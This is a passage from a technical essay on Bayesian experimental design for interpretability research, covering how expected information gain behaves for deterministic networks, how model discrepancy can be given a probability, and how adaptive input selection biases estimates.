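In the three-head example, the theorem gives no bound. The hypothesis that no head is necessary predicts survival whichever heads the experimenter removes, so its average prediction is always 1, and c* and λ are both 1. Halving still finishes in three steps. Nowak's conditions are sufficient for good performance, but a set of knockout experiments can perform well without meeting them.

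The theorem assumes that the true hypothesis is on the list and that the answers are correct. Nowak also considers answers that are sometimes wrong. The simplest remedy is to repeat each experiment and take a majority vote, which works if the errors are independent across repeats. A deterministic network returns the same answer every time, so repeating an experiment doesn't help. If an answer contradicts the best hypothesis, the hypothesis is wrong about that input.

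### Letting the noise go to zero

Many readouts are continuous, the logit difference among them, and hypotheses can be continuous too. A hypothesis might include a number for how strongly a head writes to the output. To see what happens to the EIG, add some artificial noise to the outcome and then take it away:

y = g(θ,ξ) + σε

Here g(θ,ξ) is the vector of d numbers that hypothesis θ predicts for design ξ. The term ε is standard Gaussian noise, independent for each number, and σ sets the size of the noise.

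Continuous outcomes require differential entropy, which uses an integral over the probability density instead of a sum over outcomes. For a quantity spread evenly over an interval of width w, it is log₂ w, so it depends on the units and is negative when w is less than 1.

If θ is known, only the noise is left to predict, and its differential entropy is

h(y|θ,ξ) = d log σ + (d/2) log(2πe)

As σ goes to zero this goes to minus infinity. Meanwhile y gets closer to the bare prediction, so h(y|ξ) approaches h(g(θ,ξ)), which measures how much the predictions vary from one hypothesis to another. This holds if the predictions have finite variance and are spread smoothly over all d dimensions. Subtracting gives

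EIG(ξ) ≈ d log(1/σ) + h(g(θ,ξ)) − (d/2) log(2πe)

which grows without limit as σ shrinks. Shwartz-Ziv and Alemi (2019), in *Information in Infinite Ensembles of Infinitely-Wide Neural Networks*, give an exact formula for a case that can serve as a check, where the relationship is linear and everything follows a bell curve:

I = ½ Σ log(1 + sᵢ²/σ²)

In that formula, sᵢ is in effect the standard deviation of the prediction along direction i. When σ is small, each term is close to log(sᵢ/σ), as the approximation requires. For a single readout with s = 1, the EIG is 3.3 bits at σ = 0.1 and 13.3 bits at σ = 0.0001. Each tenfold reduction in σ adds 3.3 bits per dimension.

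An infinite score needn't be fatal, because design only requires comparisons. If two designs have the same d and the same σ, the terms containing σ cancel, and the difference between their scores approaches

h(g(θ,ξ₁)) − h(g(θ,ξ₂))

This is maximum entropy sampling again, with differential entropy. For example, if the predictions follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 under one knockout and 1 under another, the first is better by one bit in the limit. If the two designs have different noise levels, the comparison also depends on the ratio of those levels, however small both become. *Certified Bayesian optimal experimental design* (2026) explains the intuition as a signal-to-noise ratio, where maximizing EIG under bell-curve noise means finding the parts of the data whose variance is largest relative to the noise.

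The limit can also rank designs poorly. Suppose that under design 1 the predicted logit differences are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Under design 2, half the hypotheses predict values near 0 and half predict values near 10, with each half spread over a width of 0.1. The differential entropies are 0 bits and −2.3 bits, so design 1 ranks higher in the limit. With σ = 1, design 2 yields about 1 bit because it still separates the two groups, while design 1 yields less than 0.06 bits. Most researchers would rather run design 2. Design 1 ranks higher in the limit because, with perfect precision, fine distinctions within a group count as much as the large distinction between groups.

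### Why more numbers always win

If the designs differ in dimension, the d log(1/σ) terms no longer cancel, and the design with more dimensions has the larger expected information gain once σ is small enough.

Suppose one experiment measures a single quantity whose predictions have a standard deviation of 1, and another measures two quantities that depend on separate parts of the hypothesis, each with a standard deviation of only 0.01. When the noise level σ is 0.01, the single quantity yields 6.6 bits and the pair yields 1 bit. The two experiments are equal at σ = 0.0001. At σ = 0.000001, the single quantity yields 19.9 bits and the pair yields 26.6, even though each quantity in the pair is a hundred times less sensitive to the hypothesis.

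Here d is the number of independent directions in which the predictions vary. Reading the same logit twice adds nothing to d, and d can't exceed the number of unknown parameters. Within that limit, an experimenter who believes answers are exact should always record more outputs. The residual stream at one position in GPT-2 small has 768 numbers, so if a hypothesis has many parameters, almost any experiment that records the whole stream would look better than the best experiment that records one logit difference, largely regardless of how well the knockout was chosen.

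### Logits or probabilities?

The logit difference between the right name and the wrong one determines the probability of the right name, if those are the only two options:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

where z is the logit difference. The relation works both ways, so anyone who knows p exactly also knows z. Shwartz-Ziv notes that mutual information stays the same when one transforms either variable in a way that can be undone. It might seem, then, that the choice between logits and probabilities can't matter.

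Adding noise of size σ to the logits is a different assumption from adding noise of size σ to the probabilities. When the logit difference z is near 0, an error of 0.01 in the probability corresponds to an error of about 0.04 in z. When z is near 3.56, the average that Wang and colleagues found, the same error in the probability corresponds to an error of about 0.4 in z, because the probability is already 0.97 and changes little with z.

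In the small-noise limit, changing the readout from the logit difference z to the probability p adds the average logarithm of the slope, p(1 − p), to the differential entropy. This can change which experiment is better, even with the same network and hypotheses. For example, the hypotheses might predict logit differences spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5 under one knockout and between 3 and 5 under another. On the logit scale, the second knockout is better by 1 bit because its range is twice as wide. On the probability scale, the first is better by 2.8 bits, because its predictions run from 0.38 to 0.62 and those for the second only from 0.95 to 0.99.

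Loredo notes in a footnote that the logarithm of a density is strictly well defined only after one divides the density by a reference measure, but that this doesn't significantly affect the results. This is because the measure applies to the parameters, which are the same for every design. The choice of measure can matter when a researcher compares readouts on different scales. Shwartz-Ziv and Alemi trace the trouble with information in deterministic networks to the same source. They point out that mutual information doesn't depend on scale, so it can't be used alone to tell which differences are large.

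Shrinking σ also makes the score harder to calculate. *On Estimating the Gradient of the Expected Information Gain* (2023) tested several optimization methods on a toy problem with one best design, using noise of 0.1 and then 0.0001. With the smaller noise, only one method reached the same design in all 20 of its trials. The standard method, nested Monte Carlo, calculates one average inside another, and it needed so many simulations that it was no longer practical even as a check. Methods based on neural critics also have trouble with large values of mutual information.

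### A finite list of hypotheses

The EIG stays finite if there are only finitely many hypotheses, because no experiment can remove more uncertainty than there was to begin with. But it stops being useful in another way. If eight hypotheses predict eight different logit differences, one exact measurement identifies the true one, and the EIG is

EIG(ξ) = H(θ) = 3 bits

Every design for which the eight predictions all differ gets this score, whether they differ by 2 or by 0.000002. Most interventions will meet this condition if the hypotheses are at all detailed, since two different calculations rarely give exactly the same number. Many designs therefore tie for the highest score, including some whose predictions differ by less than the graphics processor's rounding error.

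Adding noise breaks the tie between knockouts. Suppose four hypotheses predict values close to 1 under one knockout and the other four predict values close to 3, while under another knockout the eight predictions are evenly spaced, 0.5 apart. With σ = 0.1, the expected information gain is about 1 bit for the first knockout and nearly 3 bits for the second. The score is now roughly the logarithm of the number of groups of predictions one can distinguish at that noise level, which is what most people would want it to measure.

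Exact answers also cause a problem after the experiment, because strict elimination eventually rejects every hypothesis that is a simplification. If all the hypotheses are simplifications, Bayes' rule fails too. It multiplies every prior by zero, so the posterior is zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

A very small σ avoids the division by zero, but the result is hardly better. Let one hypothesis miss the measured logit difference by 0.02 and another by 0.03. The logarithm of the odds between them changes by

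(0.03² − 0.02²) / (2σ²)

With σ = 0.1 the log odds change by 0.025, so the odds barely move, which seems right for two hypotheses that are both nearly correct. With σ = 0.001 the change is 250, which multiplies the odds in favour of the first hypothesis by e²⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁰⁸. On the next sentence the second hypothesis may be closer by the same margin, which would return the odds to where they started. Nowak has a gentler procedure for yes-or-no answers, which multiplies the weight of each hypothesis by β if it was wrong and by 1 − β if it was right, with β between 0 and ½. No hypothesis's weight ever reaches zero, but someone has to choose β, as with σ.

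### The same problem inside networks

Researchers who study how networks learn ran into this difficulty some years ago, in a dispute over how much information a layer carries about the network's input. Let X be the input and T the layer's activations. X determines T exactly, just as a hypothesis determines an outcome, so the same algebra applies.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, studied small networks that sorted 4,096 binary patterns into two classes. They estimated the mutual information I(X;T) during training by dividing each neuron's range into 30 bins and calculating the entropy of the binned activations. They reported that the mutual information rose and then fell, and argued that the fall, which they called compression, helps networks generalize. Saxe and colleagues repeated the experiment with 100 bins and ReLU neurons,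 which output zero for negative inputs and have no upper limit, and found no compression. According to Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021), in *Information Bottleneck*, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby replied that Saxe and colleagues didn't know how to estimate mutual information correctly.

*Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2019) considered such networks with neurons whose output always increases with their input, like the tanh neurons in the original study. It showed that I(X;T) is infinite if the input is continuous. If the input is one of a finite number of patterns, practically any weights give each pattern its own activations, however slightly they differ, so I(X;T) equals the entropy of the input. With 4,096 equally likely patterns, that is 12 bits before, during and after training. The rise and fall in the original study must therefore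 have come from how I(X;T) was estimated. When Goldfeld and colleagues made the bins smaller, the curves flattened out towards 12 bits.

Lorenzen and colleagues point out that binning also limits the estimate, because the binned entropy of a layer can't exceed the number of neurons times the logarithm of the number of bins. For two neurons and 30 bins the limit is 9.8 bits, so the estimate must be below the true 12 bits whatever the network does. With 100 bins the limit is 13.3 bits, which is above the true value. *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (2020), a review of these studies, calls estimating the quantity in a deterministic network "problematic, if not futile", and illustrates how bins wider than the gaps between clusters of activations bring the estimate close to zero.

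Goldfeld and colleagues found that the binned estimates track clustering. During training, the activations for inputs of the same class often move closer together and fall into fewer bins, so the binned entropy drops. This drop reflects a real change in the distances between activations, but mutual information doesn't depend on those distances. Similarly, if a researcher rounds a logit difference to one decimal place before calculating an EIG, the score measures how many rounded predictions differ, and it will change with the rounding.

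### Adding noise on purpose

As a remedy, Goldfeld and colleagues added Gaussian noise of size β to every hidden neuron, during both training and use, so that two inputs with nearly identical activations became hard to distinguish. The mutual information was then finite and changed as the network learned. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the ordinary network made 50 errors on the validation images. The noisy network made 51 errors with β = 0.1, 86 with β = 0.2, and about 2,200 with β = 0.5. With small β, its activations were also similar to those of the ordinary network.

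Whether training shows compression, meaning a drop in information, still depends on the noise level β. Goldfeld and colleagues trained a single neuron with four possible inputs, three in one class and one in the other. With β = 0.01, the information rose as the four outputs separated, then dropped in two steps as the three outputs of the same class merged. With a larger β, the noise hid the differences within that class from the start, so the information only rose.

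Even when the information is finite, it can be hard to estimate. Goldfeld, Greenewald and Polyanskiy (2018), in *Estimating Differential Entropy under Gaussian Convolutions*, prove that the number of samples needed in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of neurons, and that their lower bound grows faster when the noise is smaller.

The main objection to adding noise is that the noisy network isn't the one people wanted to understand. Lorenzen and colleagues call noisy networks "qualitatively different from deterministic ones", and Adilova, Geiger and Fischer (2023), in *Information Plane Analysis for Dropout Neural Networks*, object that people rarely use networks with added noise. *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Variance-Invariance-Covariance Regularization* (2023) reports that adding noise to the input harms performance much less than adding it to the activations,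 and leaves the activations more like those of the deterministic network.

Because computers store numbers with limited precision anyway, Lorenzen and colleagues instead trained networks whose activations could take only a small number of values, and calculated the information exactly. The output layer showed compression in every experiment. Among the hidden layers, only the last showed it with tanh neurons, and none did with ReLU. So both sides of the dispute had been partly right. Lorenzen and colleagues concede that their method moves the bins inside the network, but reply that the network actually computes with the rounded values.

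Adilova and colleagues studied a kind of noise that practitioners already use, dropout, which randomly disturbs neurons during training. They prove that its common form, which switches neurons off at random, leaves the information infinite, or zero if the switching blocks the flow altogether. The information can stay infinite because there is some chance that every neuron stays on and the exact answer gets through. By the same reasoning, an experimenter can't make an infinite EIG finite by choosing at random which heads to knock out. Multiplying the activations by random numbers drawn from a continuous distribution does make the information finite, under mild conditions.

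*How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* (2023) accepts that a binned or noisy estimate gives the information of "another model", but argues that the estimate is still valid. Its reason is that a theoretical bound on how much data learning requires can use the estimate when the original network's information is infinite.

The objection has less force for choosing experiments than it had in that dispute, where Goldfeld and colleagues put noise inside the network and it affected everything downstream. An experimenter who only wants to rank designs can run the network unchanged and add σε to the outcome when calculating the score. The score then measures how much a measurement would reveal if differences much smaller than σ didn't count, rather than how much an exact measurement would reveal. This is sensible if σ reflects how closely a good hypothesis can be expected to match the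 network, but arbitrary if σ was chosen only to make the calculation run.

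## How can the gap between a hypothesis and the network be given a probability?

Adding noise of size σ to the outcome keeps the expected information gain (EIG) finite, but someone has to justify the size of σ. The natural candidate is the discrepancy, since even the best available hypothesis will usually miss the network's output by a little. One can write the outcome as

y = g(θ,x,ξ) + δ(x,ξ)

where g(θ,x,ξ) is what hypothesis θ predicts for input x under design ξ, and δ(x,ξ) is the discrepancy. (The input is part of the design, but it gets its own letter here because the discrepancy can vary from sentence to sentence under the same intervention.) The discrepancy is a fixed number for each sentence and intervention, but the experimenter can express a degree of belief about it before running the network. The likelihood of an outcome y under hypothesis θ is then the probability density of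 a discrepancy equal to y − g(θ,x,ξ). So the probabilities that were made up for the knockout example could come from beliefs about how wrong a good hypothesis tends to be.

### Borrowing from computer models

Kennedy and O'Hagan treat a physical measurement as the sum of the computer model's output at its best parameter setting, a discrepancy, and measurement error. According to *A theoretical framework for calibration in computer models* (2015), they held that the discrepancy can't be zero everywhere because computer codes use simplifications that don't match reality exactly.

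Plumlee (2017), in *Bayesian calibration of inexact computer models*, gives the example of a model of a falling ball. The model leaves out the air resistance that slows the real ball and has only two adjustable parameters, the initial velocity and the acceleration due to gravity. No values of these parameters make the model match the ball's true path at every moment, though it is still useful. Kennedy and O'Hagan would describe the remaining error with a Gaussian process, under which a model that puts the ball too low after 1 second probably also puts it too low after 1.1 seconds.

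The discrepancy is easier to isolate for a network than for a physical system. A physicist's measurements contain error, and the physicist may also have to approximate a slow computer model. An interpretability researcher can read the network's output exactly, so if the hypothesis makes a definite prediction, subtracting that prediction from the output gives the exact discrepancy.

Giving the gap a probability also changes the meaning of p(θ), which becomes the probability that hypothesis θ is the best approximation on the list, rather than exactly true. Kennedy and O'Hagan similarly look for the best setting of a model they know to be imperfect. With the gap included, an output of 3.38 no longer rules out a hypothesis that predicts 3.40, and Bayes' rule still works when every hypothesis is a simplification.

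### What a tolerance assumes

Some researchers would rather set a tolerance than choose a probability distribution, for example by keeping every hypothesis that predicts the logit difference to within 0.1. Wilkinson (2013), in *Approximate Bayesian computation (ABC) gives exact results*, proved that setting a tolerance amounts to choosing a distribution.

ABC is a likelihood-free method, popular in genetics and epidemiology. Its simplest version repeatedly draws θ from the prior, simulates an outcome X, and keeps θ if X is within a tolerance τ of the observed data D. The kept values are an approximate sample from the posterior. By Wilkinson's theorem, they are also an exact sample from the posterior of a different model, in which the data equal the simulator's output at the best θ plus an independent error distributed uniformly between −τ and τ.

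The proof uses a more general rule, which keeps θ with probability π(D − X)/c. Here π is any probability density for the error, and c is a constant that stops the probability from exceeding 1. Averaging over the outcomes that the simulator produces for a given θ,

P(keep | θ) = E[π(D − X) | θ] / c

The expectation on the right is the likelihood of θ, meaning the density of observing D, if D is the simulator's output plus an error with density π. The rule therefore keeps each θ in proportion to its prior times its likelihood, as Bayes' rule requires, and rescaling the probabilities to sum to one cancels c. With a hard tolerance, π is constant between −τ and τ and zero elsewhere.

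If every hypothesis makes a definite prediction, X is the same on every run. The method then keeps exactly those hypotheses whose predictions fall within the tolerance and rescales their prior probabilities. So eliminating hypotheses with a tolerance is the same as Bayesian updating with a uniformly distributed discrepancy.

Wilkinson reinterprets an early use of ABC in this way. Pritchard and colleagues studied the history of the human Y chromosome with a tolerance of 10% on each of three summary statistics. One statistic was the number of distinct genetic types in their sample, which was 316. A 10% tolerance on this number is equivalent to assuming the true number was equally likely to be anywhere from 284 to 348.

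A geneticist can attribute some of the gap between a model and the data to measurement error. A deterministic network has practically no measurement error, so the tolerance can only describe the discrepancy between the hypothesis and the network. A researcher who accepts anything within 0.1 of the measured logit difference is in effect assuming that the best hypothesis is as likely to be wrong by 0.09 as by 0.01, and that it is never wrong by 0.11. Wilkinson thinks a uniform error distribution like this is a poor choice in most situations because it has no tails. With a normal distribution, a good hypothesis could make one large error without being ruled out.

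Wilkinson suggests choosing a distribution by dividing the discrepancy into its sources, following a framework by Goldstein and Rougier. A climate model, for example, may leave out clouds, describe economic activity too simply and use grid cells that are too large. For a circuit, the sources might be the heads it leaves out, mistakes about what the included heads do, and ablations that remove more or less information than intended. The theorem also requires the error to be independent of the prediction. That may not hold for networks, since a hypothesis that predicts a large effect can be wrong by a larger amount. In that case, the width of the error distribution should depend on the predicted effect.

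### Should a curve pass through exact data?

Statisticians disagree about a related problem, which is whether to include a noise term when fitting a Gaussian process to a program whose output has no noise. They call this term the nugget. It enters the covariance between the outputs of runs j and k:

s² [K(xⱼ,xₖ) + ν · 1(j = k)]

Here s² sets the overall variance. K is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards zero as the inputs become less similar. The nugget ν applies only when j and k are the same run. If ν is zero, the fitted curve passes through every known output and has no uncertainty there, but if ν is positive, it only passes near them.

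The argument for exact interpolation is that a known output has no uncertainty. If the curve fits badly between the known points, one can choose a different K. Rougier and colleagues, for example, recommend a K that allows rougher curves but still interpolates.

Gramacy and Lee (2010), in *Cases for the nugget in modeling computer experiments*, recommend a nugget even for deterministic programs, arguing that a fitted curve can be wrong in many ways besides measurement error. The form of K is a guess, and it usually assumes that the output varies in the same way everywhere. They tested the nugget on a sine curve with a narrow dip. In each of 100 trials, they evaluated the curve at ten random points and calculated 90% intervals for the rest. Without a nugget, coverage was below 80% in three quarters of the trials, and in the worst trial the intervals contained only 6.5% of the curve. With a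 nugget, average coverage was close to 90%.

They found a smaller difference with a NASA simulator of a rocket booster re-entering the atmosphere. Average coverage rose from 87% without a nugget to 92% with one, and worst-case coverage rose from 57% to 75%. The physics in this simulator changes abruptly near the speed of sound, and some of its runs had settled on wrong solutions. In both tests the intervals were for the program's own output, so the nugget helped even when the only goal was to predict that output.

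In *The role of the nugget term in the Gaussian process method*, Pepelyshev (2010) adds a numerical argument for including a nugget. Fitting a Gaussian process involves inverting a matrix, and the matrix's condition number measures how much the inversion magnifies rounding errors. For a sine wave without a nugget, the condition number rose from about 10⁷ with 8 points to 10³⁸ with 20, whereas ordinary computer arithmetic keeps only about 17 digits. With a nugget of a few hundredths, it was about 100. But Pepelyshev found that a nugget can also give the likelihood a second, false peak, which for some data is higher than the real one.

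There may be no setting that gives both the most accurate predictions and reliable confidence intervals. Wang (2020), in *On the Inference of Applying Gaussian Process Modeling to a Deterministic Function*, studied fixed functions that are smoother than typical draws from the Gaussian process, with the variance estimated by maximum likelihood, a standard method. If the data are exact and the curve interpolates them, the intervals are unreliable. If the data are noisy, then for any imposed nugget, either the predictions are less accurate than they could be or the intervals are unreliable. So it's a good idea to check the intervals' coverage on runs not used in the fit.

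Networks probably have abrupt changes of their own, for example when removing one more head activates backup heads. This is a reason to include a nugget. In experimental design, however, treating the nugget as measurement noise leaves some uncertainty about queries already run. The EIG of repeating them is then positive, and a design algorithm may waste runs on them. Attaching the nugget to the query instead of the run avoids this problem. Each new combination of sentence and intervention then has its own small unpredictable component, which stays the same when that combination is run again. Neighbouring queries can still differ abruptly, but no uncertainty remains about queries already run.

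### Twenty residuals that count as two

Measurement noise is independent from one run to the next, so it averages out, but discrepancy does not. The same query always returns the same residual, and similar queries tend to return similar ones. For example, a hypothesis that omits a backup head will probably underestimate the logit difference after a knockout on most Mary-and-John sentences.

Suppose n residuals each have variance s² and every pair has correlation ρ. The variance of their average is s²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. Independent residuals would have an average with the same variance if there were only

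n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

of them. This is the effective sample size. With 20 queries and a correlation of 0.5, it is 20/10.5, or about 1.9. Adding more queries of the same kind hardly helps, because n_eff can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 2. If the correlation is 1, as when one repeats the same query, n_eff is 1 however many runs one does.

Treating such residuals as independent can make an experimenter far too confident. Let s = 0.5, and let two hypotheses make predictions that differ by 0.4 on every sentence. Over 20 sentences, the first misses by 0.1 on average and the second by 0.5. If the discrepancy follows a bell curve, the logarithm of the odds in favour of the first changes by

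n_eff × (0.5² − 0.1²) / (2 × 0.5²) = 0.48 n_eff

With 20 independent residuals this is 9.6, which would take a researcher from even odds to about 15,000 to 1. With n_eff = 1.9 it is 0.91, and the odds would be 2.5 to 1. Treating the residuals as independent would also make a 95% confidence interval for the average effect too narrow by a factor of 3.2, so it would contain the true value only about 45% of the time.

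Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014), in *Learning about physical parameters*, show the same kind of failure with a simple model of a machine. Leaving out the discrepancy made their estimates biased and overconfident.

Correlated discrepancy can also be useful, because subtracting one residual from another removes what they share. If two residuals each have variance s², their difference has variance 2s² when they are independent, but only 0.2s² when their correlation is 0.9. If two knockouts on the same sentence have similar discrepancies, an experimenter can learn more from the difference between their effects than from either effect alone, provided the hypotheses predict different values for that difference.

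### Measuring it on held-out interventions

A researcher can estimate the discrepancy by holding out some interventions, fitting any free parameters of the hypothesis to the others, and calculating the residuals on the held-out ones. It's important to hold out whole interventions, because if the researcher holds out random runs, the same knockout will appear in both sets and the fitted parameters may absorb its share of the discrepancy.

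Suppose there are 30 held-out knockouts with 20 sentences each. The residuals have a variance of 0.125 across sentences within a knockout, and the 30 knockout averages have a variance of 0.131. Sentence-to-sentence variation accounts for 0.125/20 ≈ 0.006 of the variance of the averages, which leaves 0.125 for the part of the discrepancy that all sentences under a knockout share. The total variance is therefore 0.25, so s = 0.5, and half of it is shared, so ρ = 0.5, which are the values used above. The 600 runs contain only 30 draws of the shared part, so the estimate of its variance has a standard error of about 26%.

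mogp-emulator's *Discussion: Formal Assessment of Model Discrepancy*, part of the documentation for a software package, describes a more general version of this approach. It writes the variance of the discrepancy in terms of a few unknown parameters and learns those from observations. One could give the correlation separate parameters for queries that share a sentence, a knockout or a template.

The residuals should come from the best hypothesis, since the discrepancy is defined for that one, but the experimenter doesn't know which hypothesis is best. Using the one that best fits the held-out interventions will make the discrepancy look a little too small, because its good fit may be partly due to chance. Computing its residuals on a second set of held-out interventions would correct this.

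A bigger problem is that the estimate of s depends on the choice of interventions. For the 26-head circuit in GPT-2 small, an estimate from random knockouts would have been much too small for the knockouts that the greedy search found. An algorithm that searches for informative experiments may also select unusual interventions, so the held-out set should include interventions that the same algorithm selected.

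The estimated discrepancy then affects which designs score well. For bell-curve uncertainty and a linear model, the earlier formula for the EIG still applies, with the discrepancy in place of the noise. For a single readout it is

EIG = ½ log₂(1 + v/s²)

where v is the variance of the predictions across hypotheses. Suppose the predictions for one knockout have a standard deviation of 1 and those for another have a standard deviation of 2. If both have the same tiny σ, the second knockout is better by one bit. But suppose the hypotheses are good at predicting the first knockout, with a discrepancy of 0.2, and poor at predicting the second, with a discrepancy of 1. Then the first is worth 2.35 bits and the second 1.16, so the ranking reverses.

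If the residuals on different sentences have a correlation of 0.5, running the second knockout on 20 sentences instead of one would raise its EIG only from 1.16 to 1.55 bits. An experimenter who assumed the residuals were independent would expect 3.17 bits. Running two different knockouts on one sentence each would give 1.58 bits, slightly more than running one knockout on 20 sentences, if both knockouts measure the same unknown quantity equally well and their discrepancies are unrelated.

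### Can a discrepancy term excuse anything?

A researcher could save any hypothesis by blaming its failures on δ. Commentators on Kennedy and O'Hagan's original paper raised a version of this problem. They pointed out that the effects of the parameters and the discrepancy can be impossible to tell apart, according to *Variational Calibration of Computer Models* (2018).

For example, suppose that under a hypothesis, removing k heads lowers the logit difference by θk, and in the network it falls by exactly 1.2 per head. The data fit θ = 1.2 with no discrepancy, but they also fit θ = 1 with a discrepancy that lowers the logit difference by another 0.2k. More knockouts of the same kind can't separate the two, so the estimate of θ depends on which discrepancies the researcher considered plausible beforehand. *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (2026)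 warns that the prior on the discrepancy may keep influencing the estimated parameters no matter how much data one collects.

Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan found in their machine example that a Gaussian process discrepancy gave correct predictions within the range of the data, but that they recovered the true parameter only when they also used realistic prior information about the discrepancy. Tuo and Wu (2017), in *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration model*, likewise describe the method as unstable for estimating parameters and more robust for prediction. This is a problem for interpretability researchers, who want to know θ and can already get GPT-2 small's output by running it.

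The size of the discrepancy matters as well as its shape. Suppose two hypotheses predict falls of 1.0 and 2.0, and the observed fall is 1.9. If s = 0.2, the data favour the second hypothesis by about 22,000 to 1. If s = 2, they favour it by only 1.1 to 1. With a very wide discrepancy, the data still slightly favour the better hypothesis but can't rule out either one.

As a precaution, the researcher can fix the distribution of δ using held-out interventions before running the experiment meant to decide between the hypotheses. Alternatively, the researcher can give each hypothesis its own discrepancy, sized to match its residuals. This still penalizes a poor hypothesis. One that typically misses by 0.9 must spread its probability nine times as widely as one that typically misses by 0.1, so each independent query lowers its likelihood relative to the other's by a factor of about nine.

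One can also restrict the form of the discrepancy δ. *Physical Parameter Calibration* (2022) describes a method by Plumlee that requires δ to be orthogonal to the gradient of the computer model, so that it can't have the same effect as a change in the parameters. In the example with k heads, the gradient of θk with respect to θ is k, so the sum of k times δ over the design points must be zero. This rules out a discrepancy of −0.2k and makes θ the best-fitting slope. A list of different circuits has no gradient. The closest equivalent would be to rule out any δ that matches the difference between two circuits' predictions, but this could wrongly exclude a real discrepancy of that form.

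A useful informal check, though it can't prove anything, is to compare the hypothesis with a baseline that has the same discrepancy term but no mechanism and predicts only the average effect. If adding the hypothesis doesn't improve predictions for held-out interventions, the discrepancy term was responsible for the good fit, and the data don't support the hypothesis.

### Designing experiments to find the error

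The EIG is calculated as if one of the listed hypotheses were true, so it doesn't measure an experiment's value in showing that the whole list is wrong. *Metrics for Bayesian Optimal Experiment Design under Model Misspecification* (Catanach and Das, 2023) proposes two additional scores that compare the experimenter's model M with an alternative M* that may be the true one.

Expected discriminatory information (EDI) measures how well an experiment can reveal that M is wrong:

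EDI(ξ) = E[log p(y|ξ,M*) − log p(y|ξ,M)]

The average is over outcomes that M* generates. The score is large if M* often produces outcomes that are very improbable under M.

In the earlier example of three heads that back each other up, the experimenter had one hypothesis left, that no head is necessary, so removing all three had an EIG of zero. Let M be that hypothesis, with a 1% chance of being wrong about any outcome, and let M* be the backup family, in which four sets of heads are still possible. Removing all three heads breaks the behaviour under all four, so this experiment has an EDI of log₂(1/0.01), or 6.6 bits. Removing a particular pair breaks it under only one of the four and has an EDI of 0.9 bits. Removing all three is now the best experiment, despite its EIG of zero, but calculating this requires someone to have already thought of backup heads.

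The other score, expected generalized information gain (EGIG), measures how much the experimenter learns about the right answer when M* generates the data but the experimenter analyzes them with M. It can be negative. For example, with two equally likely hypotheses, an analysis scores 0.85 bits if it ends with probability 0.9 on the right one and −2.3 bits if it ends with probability 0.9 on the wrong one.

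Catanach and Das tested these scores on two simulated mechanical systems. In one, the experimenter's model had a single mass on a spring, but the simulated system had a second mass attached to it. Measuring only velocity gave the highest EIG, but a sensor that combined position and velocity was better at detecting the second mass. In the other, a simplified F-16 aircraft, they looked for sensors whose EGIG changed little when the model was slightly wrong. This sensitivity varied about fourfold among designs, much more than the EIG did, so a design with slightly lower EIG could be considerably more robust.

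Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues (2026), in *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design*, choose the design that does best in the worst case over all joint distributions of hypotheses and outcomes within a set distance of the experimenter's model. The experimenter therefore doesn't have to name an alternative. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log ratio between two probability distributions. The resulting score, Sibson's α-mutual information, equals the ordinary EIG when α = 1 and falls towards zero as α does. For α near 1, it's roughly the EIG minus a penalty for designs whose information gain varies a lot between outcomes.

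The same argument changes the update after the experiment, by raising the likelihood to the power α:

p(θ|y,ξ) ∝ p(θ) p(y|θ,ξ)^α

In the example with 20 correlated residuals, setting α to 1/10.5 (about 0.095) would reduce the overconfident odds of 15,000 to 1 to the correct 2.5 to 1. But a fixed α isn't a substitute for modelling the correlation, because it lets the evidence grow without limit as queries are added, even though a shared discrepancy limits the evidence to the equivalent of two independent queries.

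Abdulsamad and colleagues tested the method on simulated data that were noisier than the experimenter assumed. In an A/B test, which compares the success rates of two options, the best value of α reduced the typical error of the estimates from 0.106 to 0.071. In a linear regression, the error with optimal designs fell only from 0.257 to 0.247. With random designs, it fell from 0.68 to 0.46, so much of the benefit there came from the gentler update and little from choosing better experiments. Abdulsamad and colleagues call α a subjective choice and acknowledge that planning for the worst case can make designs too conservative.

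This method also needs a discrepancy term already in place when the network is deterministic. If a hypothesis gives probability 1 to an output of exactly 3.40, any distribution in which it produces 3.38 is infinitely far away in Kullback–Leibler divergence. Without the term, the worst case would cover different beliefs about which hypothesis is right, but not the possibility that a hypothesis is slightly wrong about the output.

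## What changes when inputs are chosen instead of drawn at random?

The standard errors given earlier for a population effect, such as 5% with 100 sentences, assume that the sentences are a random sample. An adaptive method picks sentences on which the hypotheses disagree or the outcome is hard to predict. These tend to be unusual, so their average effect can be far from the population average.

Suppose a pool contains 1,000 sentences, and a knockout has an effect of 1 on 100 of them and 0 on the rest. The average effect is 0.1, but if a method picks 50 sentences of each kind, the average over its sample is 0.5. Inverse-probability weighting corrects this by dividing each sentence's effect by the chance that the sentence was picked. An affected sentence had a 50/100 chance of being picked, so its weight is 2, and an unaffected one had a 50/900 chance, so its weight is 18. The weighted total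 is 50 × 2 × 1 + 50 × 18 × 0 = 100, and dividing by 1,000 gives 0.1.

This fails if some sentences have no chance of selection. If the method can never pick 40 of the affected sentences, perhaps because it skips long ones, the estimate will average 0.06 however many sentences it runs. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth, 2021) shows that, in general, the shortfall is the total effect on the excluded inputs divided by the size of the pool. A rule that always runs the sentence with the highest expected information gain (EIG) excludes every other sentence at each step. One remedy is to pick at random in, say, 10% of cases and follow the rule in the rest.

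### Weights for a method that adapts

An adaptive method changes its selection probabilities after every run and doesn't need to run any sentence twice, so a sentence's overall chance of selection is hard to calculate. Farquhar and colleagues avoid this calculation by making a new estimate at each step. Before run m, the experimenter knows the effects on m − 1 sentences exactly. The method picks the next sentence with probability q_m, and dividing its effect by q_m gives an unbiased estimate of the total effect on the sentences not yet run. Adding the known effects and dividing the sum by the pool size N gives an unbiased estimate of the pool average.

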